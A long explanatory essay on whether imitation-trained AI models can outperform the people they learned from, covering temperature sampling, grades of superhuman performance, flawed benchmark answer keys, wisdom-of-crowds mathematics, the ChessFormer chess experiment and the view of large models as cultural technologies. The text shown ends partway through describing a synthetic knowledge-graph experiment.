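# General Intelligence or Aggregation: How to Tell When an AI System Outperforms the People It Learned From

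## What it means to outperform the people a system learned from

In imitation training, an AI system learns to predict what people did, such as the next word they wrote, the next move they played, or the label they put on a picture. The people who produced the data are the system's training population. The method doesn't reward the system for outperforming them, so we might expect the system to do about as well as they did, or a little worse.

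A model sometimes outperforms the people it learned from. The technical term is transcendence, which means that the model scores higher on average than the best single member of its training population. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained one model to predict the moves of chess players rated no higher than 1000, and another on players rated up to 1300. With the right setting at playing time, both models reached a rating of about 1500.

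A model may outperform the people it learned from for any of three reasons. It may aggregate, combining answers those people already gave into a better one. It may generalise, having learned a rule or structure that gives right answers on inputs unlike any in the data. Or the gain may come from feedback on results, search, or data from elsewhere rather than from imitation. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) divides aggregation into denoising, where people's separate mistakes cancel, and selection, where the model follows the sources who know about each question. If aggregation explains the whole gain, imitation stops helping near the best result people could get by pooling the answers they already have, whereas generalisation has no such obvious limit.

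### How imitation training works

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, though in the chess models they were single characters in the written record of a game. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the phrase "so long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

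Training compares those probabilities with what the person wrote. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The loss is about 0.8 (−ln 0.44) if the writer put "all" and about 2.5 (−ln 0.08) if the writer put "that". An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores, to lower the average loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the collection contained more than 15 trillion tokens.

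A model achieves the lowest average loss by matching the frequencies in the data. Suppose 100 players reached the same chess position, and 60 moved a rook while 40 moved the queen. The best-fitting model gives the rook move a probability of 0.6 and the queen move 0.4. The loss doesn't depend on how good either move was.

To generate text or play a game, a program picks one item according to the probabilities, adds it to the record and runs the model again. Temperature, written τ, governs the pick. The program divides every score *u* by τ before applying softmax, so that the probability of item *i* is

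$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of τ = 1, the probabilities stay as training left them. In the four-word example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable item. In the chess position, a temperature of 1 produces the queen move four times in ten, while a temperature near zero produces the rook move practically every time. The same network can play much better at one temperature than at the other, and the chess models needed the near-zero setting to reach a rating of 1500.

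Commercial chatbots are harder to interpret than the chess models because their training includes more than imitation. Developers pretrain them on web text, then train them on example requests with correct responses, and then on people's choices between two candidate responses. The first two stages are imitation. The third rewards whichever response people prefer, and people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written. Jurafsky and Martin also list reinforcement learning for reasoning among the later stages. So if a chatbot outperforms the people it learned from, we can't conclude without further evidence that imitation was responsible.

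### Four grades of "better than humans"

"Better than the people it learned from" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes four grades. Let *a* be the right answer to a question, *ā* the model's answer, *âᵢ* the answer of person *i* out of *n* people, and *E* the average over questions. The model's error is the average squared distance of its answers from the right ones, *E*[(*a* − *ā*)²]. A model earns a grade if its error is no larger than the quantity in the right-hand column.

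| Grade | What the model must match or beat | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person's error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Medium | The error of the averaged answer | $E\big[(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2\big]$ |
| Strong | The error of the best single person | $\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | The error of whoever comes closest on each question | $E\big[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2\big]$ |

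Transcendence corresponds to the strong grade, except that the model must do better than the best person, so a tie does not count. An invented example with three people, A, B and C, shows how the grades differ.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 10 | 20 | 30 | |
| A | 10 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| B | 16 | 14 | 30 | 24 |
| C | 7 | 23 | 33 | 9 |
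| Average of A, B and C | 11 | 21 | 29 | 1 |
| Closest person | 10 (A) | 23 (C) | 30 (B) | 3 |
| Model | 12 | 22 | 28 | 4 |

The model's error of 4 is below the average person's error of (24 + 24 + 9)/3 = 19. It is also below C's error of 9, the lowest of the three, so the model has outperformed all three people. But averaging their answers would have given an error of 1, and choosing the best person to ask on each question would have given an error of 3. The model therefore earns the weak and strong grades but fails the medium and super-strong ones.

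The average of several people's answers is not always harder to beat than the best person's answers. If C were right every time and A and B each answered 6 too high, the average would be 4 too high, so its squared error would be 16 while C's would be zero. This is why Cunningham declined to rank the medium and strong grades against each other.

Cunningham also argued that an imitator could reach every grade except super-strong through noise reduction and pooled expertise, and that super-strong would take something more, such as interpolating between people's answers or starting from better assumptions than theirs. For numerical questions, this overstates what super-strong requires. The plain average in the table reaches that grade, with an error of 1 against 3, because the three people erred on both sides of the truth on question 2 and their average was closer to it than any of their answers.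 The argument holds up better when people choose among fixed options, because a majority vote can only return an answer that somebody gave, so it can at most tie with the person who did best on that question.

Published comparisons often fail to distinguish these grades. SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests that was once a standard benchmark, lists a "human baseline" for each test. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced where these figures came from. On a test of word meanings, the baseline of 80% was an average of individual scores, which is the bar for the weak grade. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the baseline of 93.6% came from a majority vote among five people per question, which is closer to the medium grade. Neither baseline is the score of the best person. For six of the ten tests,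 the human figure was also based on just 100 questions, in one case about 3% of the number the systems had to answer. The best systems passed the human baseline on six of the ten tests, but those baselines did not all measure the same kind of human performance.

### When human labels are the answer key

A worse problem arises when the people being compared with the system also wrote the answer key. The system then loses a point whenever it corrects one of their mistakes and gains one whenever it repeats one, so above a certain level, better performance lowers the score.

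In *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), a test of mathematical modelling, the answer key for one problem used a value from a published paper, and that value was wrong. Until the benchmark's makers found the mistake, the twelve models that reported the correct value scored 49.82%, while the two that matched the paper's error scored 100%.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that served for years as the main test of image recognition. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had five people re-judge each of the 24,889 test images on which models and the original label did not all agree. In some cases, a model and the original label differed and the new judgements matched only one of them. For early models, that was usually the label. For recent models, it was usually the model's answer, which the benchmark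 had counted as a mistake. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an estimate that 5.83% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. If so, a system that made no mistakes could score only about 94%.

A flawed answer key can also make a system look better than it is. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a system choosing at random among the correct labels would match the key on 29.9% of these photographs. Two leading models matched it on 71.1%. They had learned which of several correct labels the labelling process tended to produce, so they were imitating that process more successfully without being any better at recognising what was in the photographs.

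Answer keys written by experts also contain errors. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 apparent model errors whose source they identified, 194 came from a defective question or reference answer, 95 came from faulty grading, and only 19 were mistakes by the model. After corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The corrected score covers only the 116 of 202 questions that survived the audit. In many cases, though, the model had solved a discarded question correctly and the key was wrong, so the gain does not come only from dropping questions the model got wrong.

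A system can sometimes be shown to be more accurate than people even when nobody knows the true answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) distinguishes a system's agreement with human labels from its accuracy against the unobserved truth, and uses the first to derive limits on the second. If two annotators are each right with probability *p*, and are both right at least as often as they would be by chance, then they agree at least *p*² of the time. Annotators who agree on 81% of items can therefore be right on at most 90%. The system's agreement with the combined human labels serves as a lower limit on its accuracy. If that limit exceeds the humans' upper limit, the system is more accurate than they are.

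Xu and colleagues applied this to a test of 10,000 sentence pairs, in which five annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average annotator could be right on at most 90.4% of the pairs, and the best model agreed with the combined labels on 91.9%. They calculated, with more than 99.9% confidence, that the model beat the average annotator.

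That is only the weak grade, and it assumes that when the combined human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Imitation makes this assumption less likely to hold, because a model that has learned its annotators' habits may well repeat their wrong answer, much as the image models learned the habits behind "desktop computer". Xu and colleagues could check the assumption only on toy tasks where the truth was known, such as finding the most common colour among scattered shapes. It held there, but those models had not learned from labels made by fallible people.

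The surer remedy is an answer key that does not depend on the labellers. Chess has one because each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, whatever anybody thought of the moves. For image recognition, Cunningham suggested photographing a dog, so the right answer is known, and then blurring the picture until people struggle with it. Some tasks cannot have such a key. An ordinary sentence means what people take it to mean, so a system can interpret it more consistently than individual readers do, but it cannot be right where all of them are wrong.

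Even with a perfect answer key, a high score does not show general intelligence, if that means the ability to give good answers across many different kinds of task, including kinds for which the training data held no answers to copy or combine. A score measures how many answers are right, not how the system reached them. The best performer in the table of A, B and C was an average, which is calculated without any knowledge of the questions. Zhang and colleagues wrote of their own chess models that denoising gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Success on set questions also does not automatically carry over to open ones. Ansari and colleagues found that frontier models come close to full marks on most of the corrected physics tests, then set GPT-based agents to work on several unsolved problems in theoretical physics. As of September 2026, the agents had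 not fully solved any of them.

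## The view that it is aggregation: many people's mistakes cancel

In 1906, the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 guesses at the weight of an ox from a contest at a country fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the actual weight of 1,198. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, an online essay, argues that the median was so close because some visitors guessed too high and others too low, and their mistakes mostly cancelled. It argues that a language model trained on many people's writing can likewise average out the noise in what each of them wrote, so its ability is limited by the wisdom of the crowd and not by that of any one member.

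The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, had worked out a similar result for votes in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

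Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum runs over every *k* large enough to be a majority. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when all three are (0.6³ = 0.216) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which comes to about 65%. With 11 such voters the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right 98% of the time, although each voter is no more accurate than before. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

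### What happens when people make the same mistake

Independence does most of the work in these results, and real people rarely have it. They read the same books, learn from the same teachers and fall for the same tricks. For numerical guesses, a standard formula gives the cost. If each guess has an error of variance σ² and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* guesses has an error of variance

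$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

A larger crowd reduces the independent part of the error but not the shared part. Suppose visitors to a fair are typically 50 pounds off. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses is typically 5 pounds off, and the average of 787 is less than 2 pounds off. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the average of 100 guesses is typically 16.5 pounds off, the average of 787 is still 15.9 pounds off, and adding ten million more visitors would barely reduce the error further.

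The online essay assumed that Galton's visitors knew about oxen and so had no bias. One reader pointed out that the argument still works if individuals are biased, as long as their biases cancel across the crowd. Another objected, more seriously, that denoising can lift a model above people only to the extent that noise is what holds people back, and saw no reason why bias couldn't be most of the story. How much of human error is noise is the main uncertainty in the aggregation view, and the answer probably differs from subject to subject. Blunders by tired chess players may be mostly noise, but a medical error that every textbook repeats is bias, and a model trained on those textbooks would repeat it.

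### A formula that beat the clinician it copied

Errors can cancel even when a system learns from only one person, because a person's judgements are inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). He used the judgements of 29 clinicians, who had each used questionnaire scores to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to match that clinician's judgements as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. This was a small-scale version of imitation training. On average, the clinicians' judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, while the formulas had a correlation of 0.31.

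The usual explanation is that a clinician has a reasonable policy but applies it inconsistently, so the same scores may lead to one judgement in the morning and another in the afternoon. A formula captures the policy and gives the same answer every time. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, found a similar effect in decisions about admitting students to a graduate programme.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), Dawes reported that formulas with random weights did about as well on the same psychiatric data as the formulas that copied clinicians. The random formulas were correct only in whether each score should count for or against a diagnosis, but they reached an average correlation of 0.30. So the improvement over the clinicians did not depend on recovering each clinician's policy in detail. Much of it came from adding up the scores, which happens to suit the problem.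 Even in this simple case, a copy that beats its original may owe part of its success to assumptions built into the copy.

### Why the most probable answer can beat the best expert

Zhang and colleagues turned the idea of denoising into mathematics for models that generate text or moves. They assume *k* experts. Given an input *x*, such as a chess position, expert *i* produces an output *y*, such as a move, with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). A reward function *r*(*x*, *y*) scores each output, and *R*(*f*) is the average reward that *f* earns over a set of test inputs. To make the training data, one expert, picked at random, answers each input. The model $\hat f$ learns from the result, and transcendence means that

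$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

They give the model every advantage, including unlimited data and the freedom to fit any pattern. Such a model achieves the lowest loss by reproducing the average of the experts' probabilities, $\bar f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. But a model that does this perfectly can never transcend. The reward for a mixture of experts is the average of their separate rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

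$$R(\hat f) = R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, their perfect imitator scores 60.

Galton's combined guess, which was better than almost everyone's, drew on all 787 entries. A perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 does something closer to picking one entry at random, so it is typically as wrong as a typical visitor. The proof also assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any given input. If experts mostly answer the questions they know about, even a faithful imitator might do better than each of them, but the improvement would come from selection, not denoising.

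Lowering the temperature combines the experts' answers. Near zero, the program always gives the answer with the highest average probability, which amounts to a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that if this answer scores higher on average than the best expert does, every sufficiently low temperature produces transcendence, and that if it doesn't, there is no threshold below which every temperature does. Strictly speaking, then, the gain comes from departing from imitation, because a low temperature discards the frequencies that training reproduced and keeps only the most probable answer.

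Suppose a model learns from experts answering questions that each have six possible answers. Each expert is right half the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the five wrong answers, so each wrong answer gets 10%. At a temperature of 1, the model is also right half the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the right answer's probability to 0.25/(0.25 + 5 × 0.01), or 83%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

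Now suppose a question contains a trap. Four experts in ten see through it, and the other six all choose the same tempting wrong answer. The same procedure now makes the model worse:

| | Share giving the right answer | Share giving the most popular wrong answer | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.5 | Score near τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 50% | 10% | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| Shared error | 40% | 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

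If half the questions on a test are traps like this and 60% of the experts get each of the others right, the experts again average 50%. Their vote is right on every ordinary question and wrong on every trap, so it also scores 50%, and pooling their answers doesn't improve the score.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* states the condition as uncorrelated errors, which is a little stricter than necessary. When there are many possible answers, the right one needs only to be more popular than any single wrong one, even if most people miss it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who each usually choose badly. Suppose one expert plays a bad move on the left 60% of the time and the good move in the middle 40% of the time, while the other plays a different bad move on the right 60% of the time and the same good move 40% of the time. Averaging their choices gives each bad move 30% and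 the good move 40%, so the good move comes out on top even though each expert favours a bad one.

The mathematics also covers Goldberg's case. Suppose a single expert picks a move at random half the time and plays the best move otherwise. With 20 legal moves, one of them best, the expert plays the best move 52.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. A model trained only on this expert's games and sampled at a temperature near zero would play the best move every time, and so outperform the expert.

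### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained several networks of 50 million parameters each, which they called ChessFormers, on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The full collection held about a billion games from January to October 2023, but they trained each network only on games between players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned only from the written record of each game, with no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings.

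The researchers measured the networks' strength by having them play Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable levels. They first had levels 1, 3 and 5 play several hundred games against rated programs on Lichess, which put the levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Each network then played 100 games against each level. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

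The networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, though one passage in the paper gives a rating nearer 1450 for the first. At higher temperatures their advantage over the players they learned from disappeared, as the proof predicts. The network with a cap of 1500 did not outperform its players at any temperature.

The gain also came from the kind of position where aggregation should help. Weak players often play sensibly for a while and then make one blunder. If different players blunder in different positions, a vote removes the blunders and changes little else. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the network with the 1000 cap and compared its low-temperature moves with moves sampled at a temperature of 1 from the same positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40% on average,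 but in some positions it added more than five percentage points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A game has about 38 moves, so gains of a few percentage points per move can add up.

The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 with noise added, whereas a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. Better players differ from the best because of what they don't know, and a vote can't supply knowledge that few of the voters have. As support, they measured how varied people's moves were in common positions. Their measure is 0 when everyone plays the same move and 1 when every legal move is equally common:

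$$H = \frac{-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of players who chose move *y*, and |𝒴| is the number of legal moves. The games below 1000 had the most variety on average, those below 1300 had less, and those below 1500 had the least.

This fits the explanation but is fairly weak evidence for it. There are only three networks, and the researchers offered the explanation after they had seen which one failed. Variety in moves is also an imperfect measure of how scattered the errors are, because people may play different moves when several are equally good, or agree because they all make the same mistake. A more direct test would check how often players of the same strength blunder in the same position.

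The third network may have failed for another reason. All three networks ended up at about the same strength, which we would expect if weaker players' mistakes cancel and leave play at about 1500, but also if a network of this size that isn't shown the board can't get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from. Every ChessFormer was the same size, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. If a much larger network trained on the same games, with a cap of 1000, also stopped at 1500, the limit would appear to lie in what the players knew.

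Zhang and colleagues also tested language models of various sizes on SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about short Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures gave better scores. This shows that denoising works for text, but it doesn't show transcendence, because nobody compared the models with the best of the people they had learned from. A small simulation came closer to showing it. Five artificial experts labelled 10,000 examples, each using a different random distortion of the correct rule. A simple model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

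### Voting on positions that nobody has reached

Zhang and Malach, in their plain-language account, describe a complete beginner, Ben, who plays in front of an audience of players rated 1000. Before each move, everyone in the audience shouts a suggestion, and Ben plays the loudest. Each player blunders now and then, but rarely when the others do, so Ben plays better than any of them.

The audience in the story can see Ben's actual position, but the network has only records of old games. Between about move 16 and the endgame, most positions in those records occur exactly once. So for most of a game, the network has at most one person's vote on a position, and in a new game it usually has none. The mathematics assumes that every expert has an answer for every input, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that chess breaks this assumption. They respond that the network compresses games into an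 internal representation in which related positions lie close together. When they plotted this representation, positions where the outcome was already decided fell in different regions from openings, and very similar openings fell near one another.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes the same process in language models as smoothing. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he explains that parts of the network determine which contexts to treat as similar, and how similar, so that the model can give sensible answers to new prompts. On this account, the vote on a new chess position is among people who faced similar positions.

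This is a good defence of the aggregation view, but it depends on what makes one position "like" another. Two positions can differ by one pawn and call for opposite moves. To pool the right votes, a network has to recognise which differences matter, and in chess that means keeping track of where the pieces are and what they threaten. A network that does this has learned something about the rules of chess that it couldn't have got from any vote. So the ratings could reflect denoising and still depend on a fair amount of generalisation. They don't show how much, because they measure the strength of the moves and not how the network arrived at them. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare their networks with an explicit vote by human players.

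### Earlier and later chess models

The effect does not depend on one type of network. Zhang and Malach say their main inspiration was Maia 1, an earlier program with a different design that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently plays at about 1500. Maia 1 provides useful independent support, although its developers built it to predict human moves, not to test whether imitation could outperform people.

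No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment with capped ratings since. Developers have instead trained imitation models on stronger players' games. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a network of 210 million parameters that learned from 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. In 200-game matches, it beat every other public model in the comparison that was also trained without rewards, preference tuning or search, including one with 13 times as many parameters. Unlike ChessFormer, it relies on a separate program that tracks the board and offers it only legal moves.

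Those wins came against other models, so they don't show transcendence. Badanin measured a strength of 1837 against a weakened version of Stockfish, on a different scale from Lichess ratings. Further training on games by players rated 2200 and above raised the figure to 1890. Without a common scale, we can't say whether either version plays better or worse than the people it learned from. The claim that denoising stops helping with stronger players therefore still depends on a single network from 2024.

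### Large models as cultural technologies

Some researchers think aggregation is the key to understanding large models in general. The political scientist Henry Farrell responded to the chess paper in *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, and his answer was no. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of task. Farrell read the experiment as showing a better way to extract information from a group of people that is, in some sense, more intelligent than any one of its members. He connected it with the work of Scott Page, who studies how groups with varied perspectives can make better decisions than highly trained experts who all think alike. Farrell admitted that it would be hard to design a paper that appealed more to his existing views.

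He said the chess researchers had concluded that transcendence is evidence against AGI, but this overstates their claim. They said only that denoising gives no evidence of novel solutions. Three small networks improved by removing blunders, which doesn't show whether larger systems can improve in other ways.

The fullest statement of the wider position is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Farrell, Shalizi, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. It compares large models with two kinds of earlier invention. Writing, print and libraries give people access to what others have learned. Markets and bureaucracies also compress information so that people can act on it. A buyer doesn't need to understand how a product is made, because the price summarises many facts about supply and demand. Similarly, a large model summarises an enormous body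 of human work, in text and images, and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data.

In an account by the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik illustrates the idea with the folktale of stone soup. Travellers claim they can make soup from stones, and villagers add carrots, onions and a chicken to the pot. The villagers' ingredients make the soup good, and it is richer than any of them could have made alone.

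A market can coordinate production in a way that no trader could plan, and Farrell and colleagues argue that the comparison implies a larger likely effect of large models on society, not a smaller one. But they deny that the models are intelligent agents, or that more data and computing power will make them so. They define an intelligent agent as one that perceives and acts on a changing world, builds new models of that world, revises them as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. They allow that an artificial system could do this one day, but in March 2025 they considered existing systems very far from it.

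In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell argues that language models should be good at passing on discoveries but poor at making them. Human knowledge grows because people, especially young children, try things out and see what happens. A language model learns from what people wrote down afterwards, and has no direct way to test a belief against the world and correct it. Farrell cites research in which children did better than language models at finding new causal relationships.

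This argument is strongest for models trained only by imitation and weaker for those also trained with outcome feedback, because they can learn from a proof that fails to check or a program that crashes without any person having to write down the right answer. Farrell and colleagues discuss later stages of training, but mainly the stage in which people rate a model's responses. They count those ratings as another human contribution, but a computer's check of a proof isn't one in the same sense.

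The position makes one prediction that separates it from a belief in general ability. Because training rewards average accuracy, a model should do best in situations that are common in its data and worst in those that are rare or entirely new. Farrell and Shalizi repeated this in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, and added that a model may give no sign when it is in such a rare or new situation. But the 2025 article also says that large models could help people find patterns that no individual can see. If that counts as cultural technology too, a discovery made by a model would not refute the view, and its supporters would need to specify what evidence would.

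Shalizi takes a firmer position than the others. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he calls the models a new form of information retrieval and denies that they reason or plan. He argues that they offer the stored-up intellect of many traditions, not creative intelligence. But in a footnote he leaves open whether they can achieve things that individual minds cannot. Markets, bureaucracies and scientific disciplines all do, and he says that if large models do too, he has "no idea what those feats might be". He wrote that in April 2025, so the mathematical results of 2026 are an obvious place to look for such feats.

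### Replies to the cultural-technology view

Ted Underwood, a literary scholar, accepts most of this picture but objects to treating it as a disappointment. His *A more interesting upside of AI* cites the computer scientist Christopher Manning's observation that humans are not vastly different from bonobos in sheer intelligence, and that language gave us so much more power over the world. If so, a technology that works on culture may matter more than one that imitates an individual mind. Underwood also thinks that models could help people find new forms of culture, much as writing began as a record of speech and eventually made the scientific paper possible. He doubts that perfectly general intelligence exists, which would make "aggregation or general intelligence?" a poor question.

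The most developed philosophical challenge predates the 2025 article and addresses an earlier version of the idea. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call it bibliotechnism, the view that language models, like photocopiers and printing presses, transmit content but can't create it. Models constantly produce sentences nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that this alone doesn't defeat the view. A photocopied sentence has meaning because its author meant something by it, and a new sentence built from human words and patterns may get its meaning from people in a similar, less direct way.

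They find a harder case in what they call novel reference, where a model uses a new name for a new thing. Suppose a model writing a program creates a new component, invents a name for it and uses that name through the rest of the work. No person had used the name for that component, so it is hard to see whose usage could have given it its meaning. They suggest the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to the component, which would mean the model has at least a limited form of belief, desire and intention.

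The strength of this argument depends on what beliefs and intentions are. Lederman and Mahowald rely on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes good sense of its behaviour. They treat the theory as a serious possibility rather than as established, and claim only to have found evidence of beliefs and intentions. Someone who thinks that beliefs require consciousness, or a history of contact with the world, could accept every example and still reject the conclusion. The argument is also about meaning rather than accuracy. A model could intentionally name new things and still know nothing that people hadn't already worked out, so bibliotechnism could be false even if aggregation explained every case of transcendence.

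Work by Evans, one of the position's own proponents, also complicates it. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) still hold that intelligence is social, and they expect any rapid growth in AI's abilities to come from large numbers of people and AI systems working together, not from a single superior mind. But they also describe a social process inside individual models. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, often produce what reads like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Evans and other researchers studied two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found that prompting for more of this back-and-forth improved accuracy on hard problems.

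This is hard to reconcile with Shalizi's claim that the models don't reason. It also changes what aggregation would mean. The chess networks pooled moves that people had already played, whereas a reasoning model that argues with itself proposes new answers and rejects some of them, so any aggregation is over answers the model generated. Evans and colleagues report that nobody trained the models to do this. The debates became more common when developers rewarded models only for correct answers, so this part of the gain came from outcome feedback and not from imitation alone.

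## Choosing the right source and joining separate facts

Denoising doesn't help when people make the same mistake, and people who have never studied law tend to have the same mistaken ideas about it. A model can still do well on legal questions if lawyers wrote most of the legal text it learned from. It might even answer a question that none of the people it learned from could answer, by joining facts that different people knew.

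*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* sorts these possibilities by what each assumes about the data. Denoising assumes that all the experts answer the same mix of questions and that every test question could have come up in training. Selection also assumes that every test question could have come up in training, but lets the experts specialise. The remaining mode, skill generalisation, covers test questions that do not appear in the training data and that no expert could answer alone.

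| Mode | Do all experts answer the same mix of questions? | Could the test questions have come up in training? | Who could answer them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Yes | Yes | Everyone, with scattered mistakes |
| Selection | No | Yes | At least one specialist |
| Generalisation | Not necessarily | No | Nobody alone |

### When people write about what they know

The researchers work out selection for two experts, *a* and *b*. Let $r_a(x)$ be expert *a*'s average score on question *x*, and let $g(a|x)$ be the share of the training answers to *x* that *a* wrote. A model that faithfully reproduces the mixture of their answers can outperform both of them only if

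$$E_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

where the average runs over the test questions. In words, whoever does better on a question must, on the whole, also have written more of the answers to it.

Take a lawyer and a cryptographer. Half the test questions are about law and half about cryptography, and each expert is right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. Either of them alone would score 60%. If each wrote 80% of the training answers in their own field, the model gets a legal question right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the sum is the same for cryptography. The result depends heavily on that 80%:

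| Share of each field's answers that its specialist wrote | Left side of the condition | Model's score | Each expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 78% | 60% |
| 50% | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | −0.36 | 42% | 60% |

These scores are for a temperature of 1. Unlike denoising, selection works even if the model imitates perfectly.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the model outperforms both experts. The proof adds the model's lead over the lawyer to its lead over the cryptographer, and that sum can be positive even when one of the leads is negative. Suppose the specialists again write 80% of the answers in their own fields, but the lawyer also gets 85% of the cryptography questions right. The left side is still positive, at about 0.2, but the model would score 83.5%, below the lawyer's 87.5%.

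The bottom row of the table describes subjects where the least informed people write the most. Cunningham suggests conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as examples. People who think astrology is nonsense seldom write about the character of Virgos, so most of the text a model can imitate comes from believers. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about Virgos in October 2023, it gave a matter-of-fact list of their traits. If the believers agree with one another, a low temperature makes the problem worse, because the model then gives only their answer.

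Wording a question in a specialist's vocabulary can help a model choose the right source, because the question then resembles the ones specialists answer and shifts the model towards their answers. Cunningham quotes a blogger who says that ChatGPT gives more intelligent answers to more intelligent questions, just as it gives more Spanish answers to more Spanish ones. Choosing the right source for a new question therefore takes more than counting how many sources give each answer. The model has to recognise what kind of question it is, which is already a modest form of generalisation.

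### A world of invented facts

To test all three modes, the researchers needed to know every fact in a world and who believed it. They took the structure of a graph of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. The resulting graph had about 25,000 entities, such as people and places, and 54,500 facts connecting them, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about the entities. When an expert had a fact wrong, the paragraph named a different entity of the same type, such as another place. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs. Because the names were new, the models couldn't have learned the facts before.

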